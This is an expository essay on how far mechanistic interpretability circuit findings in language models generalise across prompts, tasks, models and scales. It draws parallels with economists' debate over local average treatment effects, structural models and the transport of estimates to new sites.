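# External validity of narrow interpretability findings across tasks, models and scales

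## What a circuit finding is and what it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by working out the computations inside it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) contrasts it with behavioural methods, which examine only how a network's outputs vary with its inputs.

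The field's typical result is a circuit, a small set of a network's parts and the connections between them that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes that most of this work tailors its interpretations to one fixed task and one model. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most circuit studies have used small networks such as GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The systems people now use are far larger and perform many tasks, so the value of a circuit finding depends heavily on how far it holds beyond the task and model studied.

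### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

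Between input and output, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Leaving out details such as normalisation, Rai and colleagues write the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $f$ is the contribution of its MLP. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one and leave the rest of that layer unchanged, though the replacement will affect later layers.

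An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers that heads and MLPs produce on a particular input are their activations.

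### From a behaviour to a circuit

A circuit study starts by choosing a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose indirect object identification, in which a model has to work out who receives something. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for instance, the next word should be "Mary". They picked this task because it is linguistically meaningful and a short rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling the slots with random names, places and objects.

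The researcher then writes corrupted prompts, which resemble the originals but call for a different answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The choice of corrupted prompt matters because comparing two prompts can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with the same phrase in Italian locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. In the John and Mary pair, any part that merely registers that a name should come next does the same thing in both sentences,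 so the comparison will miss it.

The next step is to choose a metric. For this task it is usually the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda favour it because the parts of a transformer add to the logits in a roughly linear way. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but it raises the logit difference by 2 in either case. A known problem arises in runs on the corrupted prompt. The model strongly favours the wrong answer there, so an intervention that simply damages the network will lower that answer's score and look like an improvement.

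Once the prompts and metric are chosen, the researcher intervenes by patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. To test a single head, the researcher runs the corrupted sentence, saves the head's output, then runs the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own and measures the logit difference. A large fall suggests that the head matters. The researcher repeats this for every head and MLP.

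Copying in the opposite direction, from the original run into the corrupted one, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give different results. Suppose a part C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the correct name to the output only when researchers disable the heads that normally do so.

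Ablation replaces a part's output with something uninformative. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input (a form of patching). Zero is the crudest choice, since later layers may rely on the part's typical output as a baseline. Using an average removes information that varies between prompts, such as the particular name, while keeping what the prompts share, such as that a name comes next.

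Invented figures for the sentence pair show how the readings work:

| Run | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, full model | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted sentence, full model | 12.0 | 16.0 | −4.0 |
| Original sentence, head A patched from the corrupted run | 14.5 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| Original sentence, head B patched from the corrupted run | 15.9 | 12.0 | 3.9 |
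| Original sentence, everything outside the circuit ablated | 15.2 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

A difference of 4.0 means that the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John". Head A accounts for much of that difference, so researchers include it in the circuit and leave out head B, which has little effect. They use different methods to decide what to include. Wang and colleagues worked backwards by hand from the output, at each stage looking for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found. Tigges and colleagues automated the search. They scored every connection with a fast approximation to patching, then looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance while using at most 5% of its connections.

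The last row of the table is the test of faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Write $M(x)$ for the full model's logits on input $x$ and $F(x)$ for the logits once everything outside the circuit has been ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In the example this is 3.4 divided by 4.0, or 0.85, where 1 is ideal. A high score does not show that the circuit is complete, because if two separate pathways can each do the task, either one passes the test alone. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after further parts are removed from both (completeness), and whether each part of the circuit makes a difference (minimality).

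### What the study holds fixed

The 0.85 depends on both the circuit and the procedure used to measure it. In full, the invented finding is that in this network, on sentences from these templates, these parts preserve 85% of the logit difference between the two names when all other parts are set to their values on the corrupted sentence. The researcher chose the network, the templates, the parts, the replacement values and the metric, and then kept them constant.

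The prompt template is the most obvious limit on the scope of a circuit finding. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results provide no evidence about a model's behaviour outside the set of prompts used to obtain them.

When faithfulness is measured as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, the score also depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.4 and 1.5. Faithfulness is 1.09 if the logit differences are averaged before dividing, but 1.93 if the two ratios are averaged instead. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar gap in published work. They also point out that a good average can hide a circuit that overshoots badly on some prompts and falls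 short on others.

The type of ablation is a more fundamental choice, because it helps determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known in advance because its weights come from a compiler. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of its connections only for the position of each token. Replacing that signal with its value from another input changes nothing, since positions are the same in every input, so by this test the connection does not belong in the circuit. But replacing the signal with zero removes the position information the model needs, which means the connection does belong. The same network and prompts therefore yield two defensible circuits. Miller and colleagues conclude, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They also compared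 the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical.

Lastly, there is the model instance, one particular trained network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines it by its architecture, the initial values of its parameters, and its training data. The initial values depend on the seed, a number that sets the random choices of a training run. One could add the point in training at which the researcher examines the model. Tigges and colleagues note that most circuit studies examine a model at the end of its initial training, whereas the models that companies deploy often go through further training.

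### Internal validity, external validity and four kinds of transfer

A circuit finding raises two questions, which social scientists call internal and external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a methods guide for political scientists, describes internal validity as the quality of the causal inferences for a given pool of subjects. External validity concerns whether a causal relationship also holds for cases that were not studied. *External validity*, a teaching slide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes this as whether the relationship holds across variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. The distinction goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell and Stanley (1966) surveyed experimental designs and set out the factors that threaten each kind of validity.

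The vocabulary applies fairly easily to circuits. Networks correspond to persons, prompts and tasks to settings, the type of ablation to the treatment, and the metric to the outcome. A circuit finding has internal validity if the identified parts produce the behaviour in the network and on the prompts studied. Its external validity depends on what one wants to generalise it to, and there are four such targets to distinguish.

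The nearest extension of a circuit finding is to other prompts for the same task, such as the John and Mary problem in a sentence with a different structure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, and reports that a circuit from one variant often failed on another variant of the same task.

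To test transfer to other tasks, researchers check whether, for example, the heads that copy a name in this sentence do a similar job when the model has to pick an item from a list. They hope to find reusable parts and don't expect the whole circuit to reappear.

Transfer to other model instances means finding the circuit again in a different network, such as one with the same architecture and data but a new seed, or one from another developer. Transfer to other sizes is a special case of this, because size is part of the architecture. It deserves separate treatment because researchers often study a small model hoping to learn about a big one.

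For both of these one has to decide what would count as the same circuit. Trott points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same work in two networks, even with identical architecture and data. He proposes five respects in which circuits might correspond:

- function: heads in both networks do the same job, wherever they sit
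- position: they sit at a similar depth
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- relation: they connect to other parts in the same way
- configuration: they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations

A finding can carry over in some respects but not others, so the claim that "the circuit transfers" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones.

### The universality hypothesis

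Since the research programme began, researchers have hoped that circuits recur from network to network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first two were that neural networks consist of understandable features, and that weighted connections link these features into circuits. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. Later work on language models mostly builds circuits from coarser units, namely whole attention heads and MLPs.

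Their evidence came from image classifiers. They found neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, which mainly shows objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that stronger evidence would require characterising features across several layers in several models, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding correlated neurons in two networks is not enough, because a fur detector and a dog detector will fire on many of the same pictures.

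Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false, but that it would have to take a different form. They drew an analogy with biology. If every species had cells with entirely different components, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and would confine themselves to a few important species. Likewise, if universality is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of models of particular importance to society, study each from scratch, and "hope they stop changing every year". If it holds in the strongest sense, they can compile a shared "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others do not.

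Universality matters just as much for language models, and its absence would create even more work. Without it, Rai and colleagues write, each model would need a great deal of separate work for each task. Wang and colleagues were hopeful about universality when they defended studying a single task in a single small model. They likened it to a model organism in biology, a species that researchers study closely because much of what they learn from it applies to others.

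## The economists' dispute over narrow causal estimates

Economists have had a long and sometimes bad-tempered dispute over the tension between internal and external validity. Some prefer narrow estimates from experiments, or from chance events that resemble them, because the causal claims are hard to doubt. Others build structural models of how people make choices and how those choices lead to outcomes, so that they can predict what will happen under new conditions.

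### Why economists turned to experiments

By the early 1980s many economists had lost faith in their field's statistics. Imbens (2022), in *Causality in Econometrics*, describes this as a credibility crisis and singles out two papers. Edward Leamer (1983), who wrote that "hardly anyone takes data analyses seriously," compared regressions of murder rates on the use of the death penalty. He showed that a researcher could find that executions deter murder or encourage it, depending on which variables went into the model.

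Robert LaLonde (1986) checked such methods against a known answer. National Supported Work, a US job training programme, had assigned people to training at random, and the experiment showed that training raised annual earnings by about $850. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from public surveys. He then tried to recover the $850 with the best econometric methods of the day, which were supposed to correct for differences between trainees and other people. Many of the methods failed. The result helped persuade Congress to require experimental evaluations of many labour market programmes.

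*Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) disputes that LaLonde's result discredits the methods. Heckman objects that many such comparisons skipped a basic check of whether the model fits people's earnings before the programme began. He and Joseph Hotz applied that check in 1989, and the models that passed came close to the experimental result. But many empirical economists were already abandoning structural models for randomised experiments and for natural experiments, in which an accident of law, weather or administration assigns people to a treatment more or less at random. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later called this shift the credibility revolution.

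### Instruments and the effect they recover

Angrist's (1990) study of how military service affects later earnings is a standard example of a natural experiment. Comparing veterans with other men would not isolate the effect of service, because men who volunteer differ from men who don't. During the Vietnam War, however, the United States used a lottery based on dates of birth to decide which men were eligible for the draft. Eligibility was therefore random, and it made a man more likely to serve.

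Draft eligibility is an example of an instrument, something that changes who receives a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Economists had used instruments since the 1930s, usually on the assumption that the treatment had the same effect on everyone. Imbens and Angrist (1994) asked what an instrument measures when effects differ from person to person. The answer depends on how people respond to it:

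- Compliers take the treatment only if the instrument prompts them to.
- Always-takers take it either way.
- Never-takers refuse it either way.
- Defiers do the opposite of what the instrument prompts.

Kline and Walters (2018), in *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence*, set out the assumptions in three parts. The instrument must be as good as random and must affect the outcome only through the treatment. It must raise the share of people who take the treatment. There must also be no defiers, a condition economists call monotonicity.

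Any of these assumptions can fail. Imbens notes that some men avoided the draft by staying in education, moving to Canada or injuring themselves. If those actions changed their earnings, the lottery affected earnings by a route other than military service. Monotonicity is doubtful in studies that use the judge's identity as an instrument for a prison sentence, because a judge who is lenient overall may still be harsher than others on particular offences.

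Write $Z$ for the instrument (1 if it is on, 0 if off), $D$ for the treatment and $Y$ for the outcome. If the assumptions hold, the Wald ratio gives the average effect on compliers:

$$\text{LATE} = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[D \mid Z=1] - E[D \mid Z=0]}$$

The numerator is the instrument's effect on the outcome, and the denominator is its effect on the share of people treated. LATE stands for local average treatment effect, and "local" means that the average covers only people whose treatment status the instrument changes.

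This can be far from the average for everyone. Suppose a charity invites randomly chosen people by letter to a training course that affects their yearly earnings.

| Group | Share of people | Attend without a letter | Attend with a letter | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 30% | Yes | Yes | 300 |
| Compliers | 20% | No | Yes | 500 |
| Never-takers | 50% | No | No | 100 |

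Attendance is 30% without the letter and 50% with it, a difference of 0.2. The letter doesn't change whether always-takers or never-takers attend, so it raises average earnings only through the compliers, by 0.2 × 500 = 100. The Wald ratio is 100 divided by 0.2, or 500. The average effect across the whole population is 0.3 × 300 + 0.2 × 500 + 0.5 × 100 = 240. The estimate of 500 is correct for the compliers, but they are only a fifth of the population, and a larger sample would not bring the estimate closer to 240.

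A different instrument would give a different but equally correct estimate. Suppose the charity offers cash instead, which attracts the compliers and two-fifths of the never-takers. Attendance rises from 30% to 70% and average earnings rise by 100 + 20 = 120, so the ratio is 120 / 0.4 = 300.

### The critics' argument and Imbens's replies

Deaton (2009), in *Instruments of development*, and James Heckman and Sergio Urzua, in a paper of the same year, criticized the growing reliance on such estimates. The instrument determines whose effect the researcher measures, and they argued that those people may not be the ones a policy would affect. They also argued that researchers who measure an effect without any knowledge of its mechanism have no grounds for applying it to other people. If they are right, a LATE can be accurate and still be of little use. Guido Imbens replied to both papers, and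 his reply is stronger against some of these premises than others.

In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) largely concedes that the instrument determines which population the estimate covers. Deaton had compared researchers to people who control a light, let it fall anywhere, and then declare that whatever it shows is what they were looking for. Imbens responds that the data contain no information about the rest of the population. Men with a medical exemption, for example, never served, so no one has seen what they would have earned as veterans. Any estimate for the whole population must rely on assumptions for that part. Imbens would report the LATE first, then the population estimate separately, with the extra assumptions it needs.

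The econometrician Charles Manski proposes a stricter alternative, which is to report the full range of population averages that the data allow. Imbens thinks the range is useful but can hide too much, and he illustrates this with a drug trial. In a version with round figures, half the patients take the drug when doctors offer it and half refuse. Suppose the drug lowers survival by 25 percentage points among those who take it, and 25% of the refusers survive. Nobody knows how the refusers would have fared on the drug, so the average effect for all patients could be anything from −25 to +25 points. Now suppose the drug raises survival by 25 points among takers, and 75% of refusers survive. The range is again −25 to +25. A health authority would want to know which situation it was in, and only the LATE distinguishes them.

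Imbens replies that the relevance of a narrow estimate depends on the policy. The compliers are exactly the right group if a government wants to compensate men whom the draft forced into the army, but not if it is considering a universal draft. Similarly, studies that use compulsory schooling laws as an instrument measure the effect of education on people who would otherwise have left school early. Imbens considers that group highly relevant to policies on high school attendance and much less so to policies on college.

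Heckman's objection is broader. He distinguishes three tasks: evaluating a policy where it was tried, forecasting its effects somewhere else, and forecasting the effects of a policy that no one has tried. A LATE addresses a version of the first task but not the other two, yet most evaluations are meant to inform future decisions. For example, an official deciding whether to expand college places needs to know the return for the students the expansion would bring in, who may differ from the students who responded to some past change in tuition.

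Imbens thinks that evidence from the wrong population still has value. He imagines California officials who are considering smaller classes and have three studies to draw on: an experiment in Tennessee, a natural experiment in Israel and a study of chance variation in class sizes in Connecticut. None gives the effect in California, but he argues that a positive result in each should raise the officials' estimate of the benefit. He ranks the Connecticut study highest for external validity and the Tennessee experiment highest for internal validity. This is a sensible way to use imperfect evidence, but it leaves the main difficulty, how much weight each estimate deserves in California, to judgement.

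He also defends putting internal validity first. He prefers a credible average for part of the population to a doubtful average for everyone, and medical regulators make the same choice. He admits that this has drawbacks, as regulators have approved treatments and later reversed the decision after finding harm in groups under-represented in the trials. He also admits that generalizing is harder in economics than in medicine. A vaccine that prevents infection with one strain of HIV in the United States will probably work against the same strain in Africa, because the biology is stable, whereas a school reform that works in England may not suit American schools.

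That contrast is close to the critics' point about mechanisms. Deaton wrote of the "futility of trying to avoid thinking about how and why things work", but he welcomed experiments that test theoretical mechanisms instead of individual projects. Michael Keane, another structural economist, argued that all empirical work in economics, experimental or structural, depends on prior theoretical assumptions. On this view, researchers who report a LATE also have a theory of behaviour but have left it unstated.

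Imbens denies that the method lacks theory. The claim that the lottery affected earnings only through military service, for instance, rests on knowledge of how young men behaved, which no statistical procedure can supply. He also proposes a way to extrapolate from experiments. Suppose that when a price rises by one unit, average demand in state $s$ changes by

$$\theta_s = \beta_1 + \beta_2 X_s$$

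where $X_s$ is the state's average income. Take invented values of −8 for $\beta_1$ and 0.05 for $\beta_2$, with income in thousands of dollars. If average income is 40 in Tennessee and 80 in California, the effect is −6 in Tennessee and −4 in California. Anyone who applied a Tennessee experiment directly to California would overstate the fall in demand by half. A structural model that a researcher fitted to non-experimental data from Connecticut could give the right figure for California, but only if the model is sound. The researcher can test it by using it to predict the Tennessee result. A failure would count against the model and leave the experiment untouched. With enough experiments in states of different incomes, the researcher could trace how the effect varies with income without modelling household choices at all.

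This only partly answers Deaton's objection. Someone has to choose income as the characteristic to record, which requires some idea of why effects vary. Imbens agrees with Deaton that economic theory should guide the choice of settings for further experiments.

### What structural models assume

The model at the centre of this debate goes back to A. D. Roy (1951). Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y_1$ with the treatment and $Y_0$ without it. In the extended version that Heckman uses, a person also faces a cost $C$ and takes the treatment if

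$$Y_1 - Y_0 - C > 0$$

Researchers can use a model like this to predict the effects of changes that have never happened. If students compare the gain from college with its cost, a $1,000 cut in tuition should have the same effect on enrolment as a $1,000 rise in the expected gain. A researcher who has measured how enrolment responds to tuition can therefore predict how it would respond to a change in the expected gain, even if that gain has never changed. The prediction is reliable only if students do weigh gains and costs in this way.

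The main objection to structural models is that they need many assumptions that the data often can't test. Imbens illustrates this with the draft lottery. If military service has the same effect on every man's earnings, a simple structural model gives the population average, but theory rarely implies that effects are uniform. If effects vary, the researcher can still get an average by assuming that the unobserved influences on service and earnings follow a joint normal distribution. Without that assumption, the researcher would need an instrument that raises the probability of serving from nearly zero to nearly one. The lottery changed that probability by far less, so the estimate for the whole population depends on the assumed shape of a distribution that nobody has observed.

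Supporters of structural models admit much of this. Heckman recalls published estimates of how taxes and wages affect labour supply that were "sometimes absurd", and accepts that the models are hard to compute, replicate and check. In his comments on Keane's *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics*, the structural economist John Rust (2010) calls it hardly plausible that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which models of how people plan over time usually assume. Even with that assumption, researchers can't estimate how heavily people discount the future without also choosing specific formulas for people's preferences and for the unobserved factors.

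Rust defends structural models by arguing that every model is false, so a model should be judged by whether it forecasts new data better than its rivals. That is a fair standard, but it requires new data, and structural models are most attractive when a policy has no precedent and such data don't yet exist.

### Where the two approaches meet

Heckman's proposed compromise comes from Jacob Marschak, who observed in 1953 that many policy questions don't require a complete structural model. It is often enough to know some combination of the model's parameters that stays the same when policy changes, and this may be much easier to estimate than each parameter separately.

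Edward Vytlacil (2002) linked the two camps by proving that the LATE assumptions are equivalent to a Roy-type choice model that assumes no particular formulas. In that model, each person has a level of resistance to treatment, $U$, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. A person takes the treatment if $U$ is below $P(Z)$, the share of people who take it when the instrument has value $Z$. In the training example, always-takers occupy the range from 0 to 0.3, compliers 0.3 to 0.5, and never-takers 0.5 to 1. Economists who report a LATE are therefore committed to a model of choice, as their critics had claimed, but it is a much weaker model than the ones those economists had rejected.

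The effect of treatment on people at a given level of resistance is the marginal treatment effect, or MTE. If an instrument raises participation from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the LATE is the average of the MTE between those points:

$$\text{LATE}(p_1, p_2) = \frac{1}{p_2 - p_1}\int_{p_1}^{p_2} \text{MTE}(u)\,du$$

The letter covers the range from 0.3 to 0.5 and gives an estimate of 500, while the cash offer covers 0.3 to 0.7 and gives 300. Two instruments can therefore give different estimates even when both are valid. Heckman (2023), in *Interpreting IV*, shows that a LATE from one policy applies to any other policy that moves participation between the same two points, provided that the other policy works only by changing the incentives in the choice model. A phone call that raised attendance from 30% to 50% in this way would also have an average effect of 500. The letter experiment cannot be used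 to predict the effect of a scheme that raised attendance from 50% to 70%.

Kline and Walters found that a family of structural estimators, including Heckman's own two-step method, which assumes normal distributions, can produce exactly the same LATE as the Wald ratio. This holds for every estimator in the family when the instrument and treatment are both yes-or-no and the data include treated and untreated people at each value of the instrument. The models satisfy monotonicity and have enough free parameters to match the average outcome in each of the four combinations of instrument and treatment. Once they match those averages, the assumed functional form doesn't affect the estimate for compliers.

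The choice of model makes a large difference for everyone except compliers. Suppose everybody in the training example would earn 1,000 without the course. The data show the earnings of always-takers with the course, of never-takers without it, and of compliers in both states. Two models can then fill in the missing figures, one in which average earnings change in a straight line with resistance and one that uses a normal curve.

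| | Always-takers | Compliers | Never-takers | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 300 | 500 | 100 | 240 |
| Straight-line model | 300 | 500 | 780 | 580 |
| Normal model | 300 | 500 | 734 | 557 |

Both models estimate the average effect for compliers exactly but miss the population average by more than 300. The example is hard for these models because the true effects rise and then fall with resistance, while models in this family assume that effects only rise or only fall. But the researcher could not detect the error from the data. Kline and Walters conclude that structural and instrumental estimates often differ because they measure different quantities, and that people mistake this difference for a lack of robustness in the structural method.

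The match is no longer exact if the model allows defiers, or if it uses a single selection term for both treated and untreated people, as did the version of Heckman's method that LaLonde tested. In practice, the most common cause is that the model has fewer free parameters than there are averages to match, often because the researcher has added background characteristics in a simplified way.

Kline and Walters see the possibility of such a mismatch as useful, because a restricted model that still reproduces the instrumental estimates has passed a test it could have failed. Angrist and Pischke had asked for much the same in 2010, writing that "the structural estimates should line up with those derived under weaker assumptions". Kline and Walters applied the test to an experiment on Head Start, a US preschool programme. They sorted the sample into 20 groups by the LATE that their structural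 model predicted, and compared each prediction with the instrumental estimate for that group. The differences were small enough to be explained by chance (p = 0.26). Kline and Walters caution that passing such a test doesn't remove the basic uncertainty of extrapolation.

In 2022 Imbens described a convergence, mainly between statistics and econometrics. Statisticians had started from random assignment and econometricians from people's choices, and he credits the LATE framework with stating its assumptions in terms that both could follow. He recalls presenting a study of a New York fish market, written in these terms, to an audience that included the statistician David Cox, who said he understood for the first time what economists meant by simultaneous equations.

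Economists disagree less sharply than before about what to estimate, but the dispute continues. Imbens still lists the objections that compliers are hard to identify and that their relevance to policy varies by case. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, wrote that supporters and critics of randomised trials had learned from one another. But in a working paper with the same main title, he argued that trials have "no unique advantages or disadvantages" over other empirical methods in economics.

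## What happened when economists took estimates to new settings

Imbens expected a credible estimate from one place to be useful in another. Deaton and Heckman doubted it would be, unless the researcher also understood why the effect occurred. Economists have since estimated the effects of some programmes and natural experiments in so many places that they can use the estimates from some places to predict those from others. These predictions were often far off, and differences between the people in each place explained less of the error than one might expect.

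### Adjusting an estimate for a different population

The same event can have different average effects in two places simply because different people live there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a third child lowers the chance that a mother works by 10 percentage points if she finished secondary school and by 2 points if she didn't. In the country studied, 75% of mothers finished secondary school, so the average effect is 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−2) = −8 points. In a second country, only 25% did. If the effect within each group is the same there, researchers can calculate the average effect without a new study: 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × (−2) = −4 points.

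This adjustment is called reweighting. Write $\tau_{\text{study}}(x)$ for the effect on people with characteristics $x$ in the original study, and $P_{\text{target}}(x)$ for the share of such people in the new population. Then

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \sum_x \tau_{\text{study}}(x)\,P_{\text{target}}(x)$$

The formula needs two conditions, which *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) calls external overlap and external unconfoundedness. Overlap means that every kind of person in the target population also appears in the study. Unconfoundedness means that people with the same recorded characteristics respond equally, on average, in both places. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study the general problem under the name transportability. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2019) cites them for the second condition, that the relationship between the characteristics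 and the effect must not change from one population to the other.

Unconfoundedness is the harder condition to meet. Suppose employers in the second country offer cheap childcare to staff with secondary schooling, so a third child lowers those mothers' chance of working by only 4 points. The true average is then 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × (−2) = −2.5 points. The formula still gives −4 points, and the mistake can't be detected from the original study.

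### Children and mothers' work, in 61 countries

Joshua Angrist and William Evans (1998) studied how a third child affects whether American mothers work. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Since a child's sex is close to random, Angrist and Evans could use having two children of the same sex as an instrument for having a third. Twin births offer another instrument, but the two give different estimates. They also have different compliers, the mothers who have a third child because of the instrument. Twins can give an extra child to almost any mother who would otherwise have stopped at two, while the sex of the first two children matters only to parents who care about the mix.

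Angrist and Fernandez-Val (2010), in *ExtrapoLATE-ing*, propose a way to reconcile such estimates. They assume that the estimates differ only because the compliers differ in recorded characteristics. They estimate a separate LATE for each group of mothers and reweight the results to get estimates for other populations. To find a population to which both estimates apply, they use the standard statistical test of whether two instruments give the same estimate. The method would mislead if the two sets of compliers differed in unrecorded ways, or if caring for two babies at once affected a mother's work differently from having one more child later.

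Dehejia and colleagues repeated the sex-mix experiment in 142 census samples from 61 countries, going back to 1960. They measured the effect of having two children of the same sex but did not use it as an instrument, because in some countries same-sex siblings may also save their parents money, for instance on clothes, which would make the instrument invalid there.

On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points. The effect varied between samples far more than chance would explain. It was close to zero in sub-Saharan Africa and larger in richer countries. Dehejia and colleagues then used each sample to predict the effect in every other one, after adjusting for the mothers' characteristics. The errors averaged roughly zero when the two countries had similar levels of education or income, as they should if the adjustment works. But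 a gap of one standard deviation in education or income between the countries was associated with an error of about 7 or 8 points, nearly twice the average effect.

They next tested which information improved the predictions most. They held out each sample in turn and predicted its effect from all the others, using individual characteristics (such as a mother's age and education), country characteristics (such as national income and the share of women in work), both, or neither. For the chance of a third child, individual characteristics reduced the error somewhat and country characteristics reduced it much more. For mothers' work, only country characteristics helped, and they helped a great deal. These results may be partly specific to this case, because the censuses recorded few individual characteristics and the share of women in work is closely related to one of the outcomes.

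These results support Imbens's proposal to trace how an effect varies with a setting's characteristics without modelling anyone's choices, but they also show that this can take a lot of data. When Dehejia and colleagues predicted each effect from the best-matching earlier census, the errors at first ranged from −5 to +8 points. They settled between −3 and +2 points only from 1985, when 54 samples were available, and even those errors are sizeable for effects this small.

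The study also bears on where to run an experiment. Researchers who can run only one should choose a typical place like the United States in 1980, which was the best single predictor of all the other samples. If they already have several results and want to know how the effect varies, they should choose a place unlike those they have studied.

### Why the first sites can mislead

Dehejia and colleagues could use every suitable census, so nobody had picked the countries for their likely results. But trials of actual programmes usually take place where an organisation has agreed to host one. Allcott examined the consequences of this selection using an unusually large set of trials by Opower, an American company that works with electricity utilities.

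Opower posts households a two-page Home Energy Report, which compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to save. Nearly all the programmes were randomised trials, because a letter is easy to withhold from a control group. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 trials covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. The reports were similar everywhere, and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. These were good conditions for results to carry over to new places.

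Allcott used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average first-year saving at the next 101. He adjusted for characteristics such as household income, the type of heating and how a home's electricity use compared with its neighbours'. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports at the time put Opower's savings at about 2%, so the error was between a fifth and a third of the advertised effect. In a national programme, an error of that size would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity at retail prices.

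The early sites were unusual. Opower's founders began with personal contacts and cold calls, and approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities tended to join late, and the letters had less effect on their customers.

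Allcott calls this site-selection bias. It arises when the chance that a place adopts or evaluates a programme is related to how well the programme works there. If $\tau_s(x)$ is the effect at site $s$ on people with characteristics $x$, there is no such bias when

$$E[\tau_s(x)\mid \text{site studied}] = E[\tau_s(x)\mid \text{site not studied}]$$

An estimate from one study applies exactly to a new site only if the effects at the two sites are equal. With many study sites, the differences only need to cancel out on average, which is the main argument for replication. They tend to cancel if researchers choose sites at random, but otherwise even a hundred replications can all be biased in the same direction. This bias can also make a programme look worse than it is. For example, an innovative organisation may be quick to volunteer for a trial but already run so many similar schemes that one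 more adds little.

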